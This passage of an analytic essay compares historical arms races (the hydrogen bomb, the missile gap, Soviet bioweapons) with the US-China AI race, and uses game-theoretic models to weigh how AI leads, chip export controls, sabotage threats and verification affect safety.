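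On January 31, 1950, Truman told the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible (Truman, 1950). According to the Nuclear Museum, he said publicly only that the commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, explaining that he had to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

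### How the Soviet programme responded

Soviet physicists were already working on hydrogen bomb designs when Truman made his announcement. Within four days, a Soviet government committee met to discuss how to advance the project. Goncharov (1996), who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, writes in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that the government ordered work on two designs, the "Layer Cake" and the "Tube", on February 26. He says the programme intensified that year. It had successful tests in 1953 and 1955.

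The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet programme, though the committee might have met anyway. The Joint Chiefs were right to think the Soviet Union was interested in the bomb. They could not know whether the Soviets would have accepted a joint pledge, and Truman never proposed one.

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* after the government declassified the committee's report. He concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. His conclusion seems strongest on the claim that the United States could safely have waited, because that claim depends on American atomic bombs rather than Soviet goodwill.

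### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was much more powerful than scientists had predicted. Fallout made people on nearby islands gravely ill, and the United States evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of its own military personnel, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

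It took two days to evacuate Rongelap, 110 miles from the test. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to the National Security Archive.

The fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Their boat was 14 miles outside the area the navy had told ships to avoid, and nobody had warned them of a test. The navy had drawn the area to keep enemies from collecting information, not to protect health. After the accident, it made the area ten times larger.

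A physics error made the explosion too large, and scientists might have made the same error without a rival. The rivalry better explains the lack of warning. American officials wanted to hide what they were testing, so they withheld information people needed to stay safe and later refused to tell Japanese doctors what was in the radioactive ash.

The accident led to calls for a halt to testing. The Joint Chiefs rejected a halt in April 1954, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by cheating. They were now trying to protect a lead, whereas four and a half years earlier they had wanted to avoid falling behind. Testing continued, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. Still, public anger over Castle Bravo helped start the movement that led to the 1963 treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test.

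### A missile gap that did not exist

In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union began a surge of missile tests and space flights. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets would soon have that could reach the United States.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
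| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, and 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | No more than 25 |

The 1959 forecast for mid-1961 was therefore at least five times too high. Americans were mostly afraid of missiles that the Soviet Union was only predicted to build. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap came from comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to have with the number it expected the Soviet Union to build.

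Evidence against the missile gap accumulated slowly. In early 1960 a group of intelligence analysts found only one operational Soviet ICBM site, which contradicted the official estimate. In January 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined satellite photographs themselves. Gilpatric firmly believed in the gap. Soviet launchers were large enough to spot easily, but none appeared in the pictures, according to *Missile gap*. The next month McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

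Spies, intercepted communications and photographs did not close what the CIA (1975) called a major "information gap" until late 1961. Even then, the September estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published as *National Intelligence Estimate*, warned that significant gaps remained. It was better supported than earlier estimates, partly because analysts had for the first time positively identified where the Soviet Union was deploying missiles.

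Bad forecasts were only one cause of the scare. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that they contributed, but that the Soviet surge had already impressed analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an interest in sharing the blame, though the launch of the first satellite in October 1957 would have alarmed Americans whatever the agency's analysts wrote. John F. Kennedy also had a reason to keep talking about the gap, because the issue helped him in the 1960 presidential election.

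The United States kept building missiles after the missile gap proved false, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In a speech that year, McNamara explained that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but had the factories to build many more. Because the United States could not be sure what the Soviets intended, it had prepared for the worst. He admitted that it would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans.

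Satellite photographs could show how many launchers a rival had, but not what it intended. A defender that fears what its rival could build in five years has little reason to relax because the rival has built almost nothing so far. The American buildup, meant as insurance, may also have helped to create the threat. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based ICBMs than the United States, although it might have built them anyway after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

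### Giving up biological weapons did not reassure the Soviet Union

The United States took the opposite approach with biological weapons. On November 25, 1969, it announced the end of its offensive programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Britain, which had also given up its weapons, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then signed the treaty in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

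The Soviet Union did not comply. It secretly expanded its programme, apparently partly because officials thought the United States was cheating too. According to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former senior Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme, think this false belief may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

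American intelligence had encouraged the belief with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely suggested to the Soviet Union that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling this "a horrendous mistake". In the build-or-pause game, the campaign raised b, the chance that a rival is building, just before the president took a step that should have lowered it. Schelling, by contrast, had recommended helping an adversary see that no attack was coming.

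Fear probably does not explain the whole programme. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for decades before 1969, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that the deception may have reinforced a suspicion that already existed. The people who ran the programme had careers to protect, and the belief that Americans were cheating gave them a good argument for more money. A Soviet leader who wanted an advantage might also have seen the American decision as a chance to make the Soviet Union the only country with such weapons.

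The case shows that one side can speed up even after the other has really stopped, destroyed its weapons and announced this to the world. It does not show that giving up a weapon never reassures a rival, because the United States had undermined its own message and the treaty had no inspection system through which Soviet officials could have checked their suspicions.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, because admitting the real cause would have meant admitting that they had broken the treaty. Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. As with Castle Bravo, the weapon harmed people without being used in war, and secrecy kept the victims from learning the cause.

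### Do arms races usually end in war?

Four famous cases can mislead, because historians write more about arms races that ended in catastrophe or lasted for decades. In 1983, the political scientist Paul Diehl compared 86 cases, some preceded by an arms race and some not, and counted how many led to war. *Simple tests for arms races war* (2025) reproduces his results.

| | Arms race | No arms race |
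|---|---|---|
| War | 3 | 9 |
| No war | 10 | 64 |
| Share that led to war | 23% | 12% |

War was almost twice as common after an arms race, but the difference is not statistically significant. If arms races had no effect, about 1.6 of the 13 cases would be expected to lead to war, so the difference amounts to one or two wars.

The result also depends on how researchers define an arms race and which disputes they include. In 1979 Michael Wallace found a much stronger link between arms races and war. In 1997 Susan Sample tried various definitions and sets of disputes and concluded that arms races do make war more likely, but by less than Wallace had claimed.

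Even a reliable link between arms races and wars would not prove that one causes the other. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* argues that political conflicts cause both. Countries that expect to fight buy weapons, and they are also more likely to fight. It also describes how Britain and France rearmed in the mid-1930s, hoping to deter Hitler and make him negotiate. War followed, but it would be odd to blame their rearmament for it.

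Diehl's table does not separate countries that armed out of fear from countries that armed to win something, so it cannot show whether defensive racing is safer. It also counts only wars, so it would leave out accidents like Castle Bravo and Sverdlovsk, which are closer to what people fear from AI.

### Where AI differs

Governments made the main decisions in all four cases. When Germany wanted to spend less on battleships, it could cut the navy's budget. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and they need investors and customers to pay for them. A company that races for defensive reasons must therefore also offer its investors the prospect of profit. Stopping once the threat recedes may be harder for a company than for a government, because its investors will still want their return.

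AI companies also race each other. Britain's shipyards built what the navy ordered, and none could hope to dominate the rest with its own fleet. An American AI company may fear a domestic competitor as well as China, so a U.S.-China agreement would remove only some of its reasons to hurry.

The danger is different too, because nuclear weapons could destroy both sides but a government would normally have to decide to fire them. People who worry about AI think that building or testing a system could be enough to cause a disaster for everyone. The nearest parallels are Castle Bravo and Sverdlovsk, but those accidents hurt islanders, fishermen and townspeople and did not threaten the survival of either superpower. Leaders who believed that an accident could kill them all would have a stronger reason to stop than any leader in these four cases had. The history may therefore make restraint look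 harder than it would be with AI. It may also make racing look safer than it would be, since governments could learn from Castle Bravo and ban most tests nine years later.

An AI lead is also much harder to measure. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so Churchill could wait for Germany to order a ship and then order two. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show how capable a model is, and a rival may discover a better training method. Such a discovery could make a lead obsolete as suddenly as HMS Dreadnought did, but without a public launch. Defenders in an AI race will therefore have to rely more on forecasts of what a rival might soon have. In 1909 and the late 1950s, such forecasts exaggerated the threat, and the defenders built more because of them.

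## Is the race safer if the defensive side holds a large lead?

A defender that is far ahead can misjudge its rival, or stop to find out why a model misbehaves, and still finish first. This is probably the best argument for defensive racing, but it holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety and the follower does not respond to the lead by taking more risks.

### The argument for a long lead

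Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring complete military dominance (*Situational Awareness*, 2024). He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades of military research in that time.

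Aschenbrenner also expects a dangerous period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Developers might then need to stop for six months to make sure they could control it. A country two years ahead could do that and still lead by 18 months, while a country only two months ahead would fall behind. He calls this being able to "cash in" parts of the lead. He has little hope for a treaty while the race is close, since a few months of cheating could be decisive. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

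Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes two futures. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate AI. It also thinks safety talks with China will go best if the United States is far ahead.

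Part of Anthropic's case is that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse, so they are weaker evidence about which country would lose control of a superintelligence.

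Aschenbrenner clearly wants the leader to use up some of its lead, but Anthropic's paper is vaguer. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028 and mainly gives democracies time to set rules for AI. The lead could grow even while the leader slowed down, if the follower slowed down more, but the paper does not say when American companies should slow down or by how much. In September, Amodei proposed that they slow down by no more than their lead over China.

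### How much safety a lead buys

In the version of the 2013 race model used so far, no team knew anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows everyone's. If the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

In this formula, e is the follower's enmity. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake.

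In this model, the leader's own enmity does not affect its safety level, so a leader that races out of fear is exactly as careful as one that races for the prize. Whatever safety level the follower chooses, the leader can win with one that is higher by Δ, and any leader would prefer that to losing to a less careful rival. The leader's safety level depends instead on how much the follower dreads the leader's victory.

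Suppose the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety level is 0.25 if the follower is the pure defender from the earlier table, whose enmity is 0.8, and 0.45 if the follower is the pure prize-seeker, whose enmity is 0.44. To be equally safe, a leader facing the defender needs a lead 1.8 times as large as a leader facing the prize-seeker.

A leader can also make its own position worse by frightening a follower that was not afraid before. Suppose the prize-seeker with W = 80 and D = 100 comes to fear domination, raising L from 0 to 40. Its enmity rises to 0.67, and the leader's safety level falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The leader would have to extend its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 to restore its safety level to 0.45. There is some sign that this could happen with AI. Beijing called Amodei's September plan, which combined a slowdown with chip controls, a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI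 slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese government wants the chips, so its public statement may exaggerate how threatened its leaders feel.

### Should rivals know who is ahead?

A long lead makes the 2013 race safer, but most leads are not long. With two teams and μ = 1, the leader is far enough ahead for complete safety only 31 percent of the time if enmity is 0.44, and 4 percent of the time if it is 0.8. When the gap is small, both teams know it and cut safety hard. The formulas give these risks of disaster, averaged over all possible leads:

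| What the teams know | Enmity 0.44 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 37.5% |
| Only their own | 54% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 38% | 59% |

Ignorance is safest. If each team already knows its own capability, however, publishing everyone's reduces the risk.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. When states learn each other's capabilities, those with a large gap between them compete less, while closely matched states drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves. If superintelligence turns a lead of a few months into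 dominance, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, the AI race would be very decisive.

They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions count, so a careful leader protects everybody. If a follower's accident could also cause a catastrophe, the leader would have to worry about the follower's precautions as well as its own.

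### When a follower gambles

In the 2013 model, the team that is ahead always wins when every team knows the others' capabilities. But in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower can still win by deploying its AI before it is ready.

Two states learn about a risky technology over many rounds. Each has one of three levels of knowledge, which both can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. Until then, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it can build. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker, safer version. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

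A simplified case shows when a follower will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. Let p be the chance that deploying now would end the race, either in victory or in disaster, and let δ be the chance of disaster. Waiting gives the follower −e, and deploying gives it −δ − e(1 − p). It therefore gambles if

e × p > δ

With δ at 11 percent, a follower with e = 0.6 and p = 0.3 gambles, because e × p is 0.18, which is greater than 0.11. It would wait if its enmity were only 0.3, or if it were so far behind that p was only 0.15, because either change alone would lower e × p to 0.09.

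A lead can make the follower give up, but only if it is large enough. If the lead is smaller, a hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning may be more dangerous than a rival that is level. In the full model, such a follower becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a safer version. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues infer that other countries might reduce the risk by helping the follower catch up or the leader pull away, but they warn against applying this too generally and would rather reduce enmity.

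The online race described earlier gave only weak evidence that players cut corners because they were behind.

### Safety research can invite more risk

Stafford and colleagues show that when a leader spends its lead on safety research, some progress may not help. They use two examples in which one state starts a level ahead, vary the chance that a state's most capable version causes a disaster, and pick out the safest equilibrium. The thresholds for e = 0.3 are theirs, while those for e = 0.6 and the overall risks follow from their assumptions.

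| Enmity | Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | Leader | Follower | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Just under 17% | Deploys it | Deploys it | 18% |
| 0.3 | 17–20% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | 9–10% |
| 0.3 | Above 20% | Waits | Waits | 4% |
| 0.6 | Just under 31% | Deploys it | Deploys it | 33% |
| 0.6 | 31–34% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | 11–12% |
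| 0.6 | Above 34% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | 8% |

In the last row for each level of enmity, the states also use only the safer version if the follower catches up, whereas in the row above they would use the most capable version.

Suppose researchers reduce the chance of disaster from 22 to 16 percent. If e = 0.3, the overall risk rises from 4 to 17 percent, because both states stop holding back. If e = 0.6, neither state was holding back, so the overall risk falls from 24 to 17 percent. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model, whereas improving safety sometimes does.

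Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results with a rival until they have made the technology much safer, or focus on a less powerful version that states could use instead. This would be awkward for a careful AI leader, which would normally want its rivals to copy its safety methods.

The leader in this model has a strong reason to wait because the technology eventually becomes perfectly safe, but AI might not become safe during any realistic lead. When Stafford and colleagues removed the safe level, they found largely similar patterns, but a leader would then gain less by waiting.

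### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is shorter than the one Anthropic or Aschenbrenner wants. In May 2026 Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months", but called such estimates necessarily uncertain. In July it thought Chinese companies were closing the gap rapidly by training on the outputs of American models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In November Amodei wrote that American companies were "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted by StanislavKrym).

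All three estimates come from Anthropic, which has policies to promote. A shrinking lead supports its request for tighter chip controls, while a comfortable lead supports its argument that the United States can safely slow down. The estimates could still all be right. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggested that American companies had since made this kind of copying harder and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind.

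Some critics doubt that any lead can last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, pointed out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He concluded that it made no sense to give up safety for an advantage that would disappear within months. A two percent gap on tests can still represent months of work, and Anthropic thinks stricter controls could preserve the lead. But if Abiri is right, a leader loses less by using its lead for safety, because it would soon have lost the lead anyway. Stafford and colleagues instead expect a state to take more risks to exploit a temporary advantage before it disappears.

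A single American company also cannot use America's lead over China to slow down, because a company that slowed down by six months would probably lose to an American rival before a Chinese one. In the 2013 model, suppose China trails the leader by 0.2 with an enmity of 0.8, and another American company trails by 0.05 with an enmity of 0.44. If China were the only rival, the leader's safety level would be 0.25. With the American company also in the race, it falls to 0.11, even though that company has much less to fear from the leader's victory than China does.

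In July 2026, 1,386 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### Do leaders spend their leads on safety?

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next main training run is the clearest recent example of a leader giving up part of its lead. The company had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

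Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks, which is between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so most of its progress towards more capable AI could continue.

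Anthropic's security staff get six extra weeks to protect the weights before the new model exists, which could matter a great deal if someone is trying to steal them. But the rest of the world gets only a few more days to prepare for dangerous AI.

Anthropic also made a commitment that could have a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their paper, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results are not independent of Lifland's.

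| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

These estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of the delays is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

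Lifland considers the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly as practice for longer waits, but the mathematician Olle Häggström sees it as a smaller slowdown than he had expected. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

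Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has really slowed down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public announcement, someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay.

Dearnaley thinks safety problems also forced OpenAI to slow down in the autumn, by about as much as Anthropic did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies should slow down in predictable ways that others could verify. He also thought companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing. A leader that does not use the time well can give up part of its lead without becoming much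 safer.

Anthropic's strategy gives it a further reason to keep its lead, because Amodei believes a company's good example has more influence if the company is in front. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

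Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, even 24 months would not be enough. A lead of a few months could still allow time for better security or a few more tests, but those would not make superintelligence safe.

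### Could a long lead provoke an attack?

A follower that expects to lose can go further than deploying early and attack the leader's data centres or start a war before the leader becomes too strong. Germany had a similar reason to fight in 1914, before Russia finished enlarging its army. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that each side would have a strong reason to knock out its rival's AI data centres before the rival pulled irreversibly ahead.

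The most dangerous lead may be one that is large enough to look decisive but too small to make an attack hopeless. Suppose the follower is a pure defender with L = 80, war would lower its payoff by 30, and an attack has an even chance of stopping the leader. Attacking is then worthwhile if the follower thinks the leader is more than 75 percent likely to gain a decisive lead. The follower would therefore attack if it were certain it was losing, but hold back if it thought the race was close. However, a very advanced leader might be able to defend itself. If an attack had only a one in five chance of working, even a follower certain to lose would gain just 16 by attacking, which is less than the 30 it would lose from the war.

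*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the cost of bombing data centres could be far greater than the 30 assumed in the example above. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, an attack would be especially likely if it became obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

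Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to find hidden submarines and destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles before the enemy can launch them. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks. But even if Fearon is right, a government that shared Aschenbrenner's expectation might use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

Aschenbrenner hopes that the deal he would offer China would prevent a last desperate attack. But he would make the offer once it was clear that the United States would win, when China would have the most reason to attack and the least time to decide. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it would soon be unable to resist. China might find an earlier offer easier to believe, because it could still respond if the United States broke its word.

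### The danger of the winner's own power

A lead long enough to protect a country from its rivals might also allow it to dominate them. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win, but he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He warns that AI-controlled soldiers and police could obey a dictator perfectly and remove the risk of a coup or a rebellion. An elected leader with such forces would also not have to worry about soldiers refusing an illegal order. As noted earlier, Katzke and Futerman also argue that an American victory might end American democracy.

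Anthropic replies that somebody will set the rules for AI, and that elected governments should do it rather than authoritarian ones. Aschenbrenner similarly relies on the American constitutional tradition of tolerating very different values. These are good reasons to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but weaker reasons to want anyone to have a decisive lead, especially if AI could weaken the checks that make democracies safer.

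The ideal lead would be long enough to use for safety work but too short to let the leader dominate anyone. Whether such a lead exists depends on how quickly an advantage in AI becomes an advantage in power. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would bring complete dominance and that even months might be enough, so any lead long enough to help with safety would also frighten the follower. Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that dominance would take a much larger gap in capability than one or two steps. If they are right, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be much less threatening to China. But a Chinese lead of the same length would also be less threatening to the United States, which would then have less reason to race defensively.

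## What can a defender do instead of racing?

A prize-seeker has to finish first to get the prize, but a pure defender only needs to keep its rival from dominating, so it has other options. It can cut off the rival's supplies, threaten to wreck the rival's project, or agree with the rival that both will hold back. A government can also make its own companies slow down together.

The build-or-pause game roughly shows how well these options have to work. A pure defender with L = 50 (and, as before, D = 100 and r = 10 percent) builds only if it thinks its rival is more than 31 percent likely to build. In the game, a rival that tries to build AGI but never finishes does no more harm than one that never tries. So whatever the rival wants, the defender can stay out of the race if it can push the rival's chance of finishing below 31 percent.

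### Keeping chips from a rival

Denial means slowing a rival down instead of speeding oneself up. The main example is US export controls on AI chips. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China. President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

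The controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips but not from renting time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule counts remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies now need a licence to rent them in large numbers.

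It is hard to measure how much the controls slow Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of the American-designed ones. He thought computing power was the only major resource in which China meaningfully lagged. China was ahead in new electricity generating capacity, for example, adding more than ten times as much as the United States in 2024. If he is right, chips are the obvious resource to deny China. But he was speaking for Anthropic, which benefits when Chinese competitors are short of chips.

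AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises more recent figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, have reached China, which suggests that the controls leak badly. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The rule is therefore affecting business, but lost sales don't measure how many months Chinese developers have lost, and those developers may find other computing power.

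### Do chip controls alarm China?

China can't conclude from export controls that the United States is only protecting itself. A pure prize-seeker with W = 20 would want controls as much as a defender would, because it expects to lose 1 in a race that both sides join but to gain 8 if controls keep its rival from finishing. China could learn more from what American companies do with the time they gain.

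The Commerce Department announced its latest AI chip export restrictions three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and American officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The meeting still went ahead, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

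A common objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chhabra argues that China would try to stop relying on foreign suppliers in any case, and that selling it chips only helps it get by until its own are good enough.

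The small number of H200 orders gives Chhabra only weak support. China kept building its own supply after the United States relaxed the controls, but by then Chinese companies had been under controls for three years and had good reason to expect that Washington might tighten them again, as it did.

Denying China chips becomes less effective as Chinese chips improve. Suppose export controls hold China's chance of finishing at 25 percent today, and Chinese factories raise it to 40 percent in five years. The defender with L = 50 could stay out of the race now but would have to join it then, against a rival it could no longer cut off from chips. The controls would have given it five years to negotiate.

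### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, in the hope of deterring such bids. A prize-seeker with W = 20 gains 8 by building while its rival pauses. If successful sabotage would leave it with no AGI and a loss of 10, it should give up once it thinks sabotage is more than 44 percent likely to succeed.

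The rival also has to believe the threat. In the earlier example, an attack has an even chance of stopping the rival and starts a war in which the attacker loses 30. A defender with L = 50 would gain at most 25 by attacking, less than it would lose in the war, so its rival could ignore the threat, but a defender with L = 80 would gain up to 40 and might attack. This gives every defender a reason to exaggerate its fear. A threat of covert sabotage, such as a cyberattack, might be easier to believe because the attacker might lose less, but sabotage might only delay the rival.

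An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails when the first mover wins everything. Nuclear deterrence held because neither superpower could gain from a war. If AGI gives its first owner a permanent advantage, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does, and the threat of mutual destruction no longer restrains either of them.

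This is a good argument against threatening to retaliate afterwards, when the loser might be unable to. Sabotage would come before the rival finished, so it could still work if the defender noticed the bid in time, though there might not be much time. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month race, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, and about three months to go the rest of the way. A state that expected sabotage would also hide its progress and protect its data centres, which would make its rival more suspicious.

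Sabotage could also hit a country that was building AGI purely out of fear, which would give that country evidence that its fear was justified. Both sides could end up sabotaging each other, as in Root's RAND model.

### What would a defender need to check?

An agreement could calm both sides if each could tell that the other was keeping it. The defender would need to know only whether its rival was secretly building AGI and could finish before anyone stopped it, not the rival's motive. Suppose the defender thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cheat. Inspectors who would stop half of all secret projects in time would lower the chance of a successful secret project to 30 percent, which is just low enough if L is 50. If L were 100, they would have to stop 70 percent of projects.

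A limit on speed is harder to inspect than a complete stop. A lab uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so inspectors who only counted chips would not know whether it was racing. Gan also points out that an equal slowdown keeps everyone's place in the race, and a secret advance still improves the cheater's odds. Inspectors would have to discover such an advance quickly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden capabilities can make a limit on speed impossible to sustain.

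### What Trump and Xi agreed

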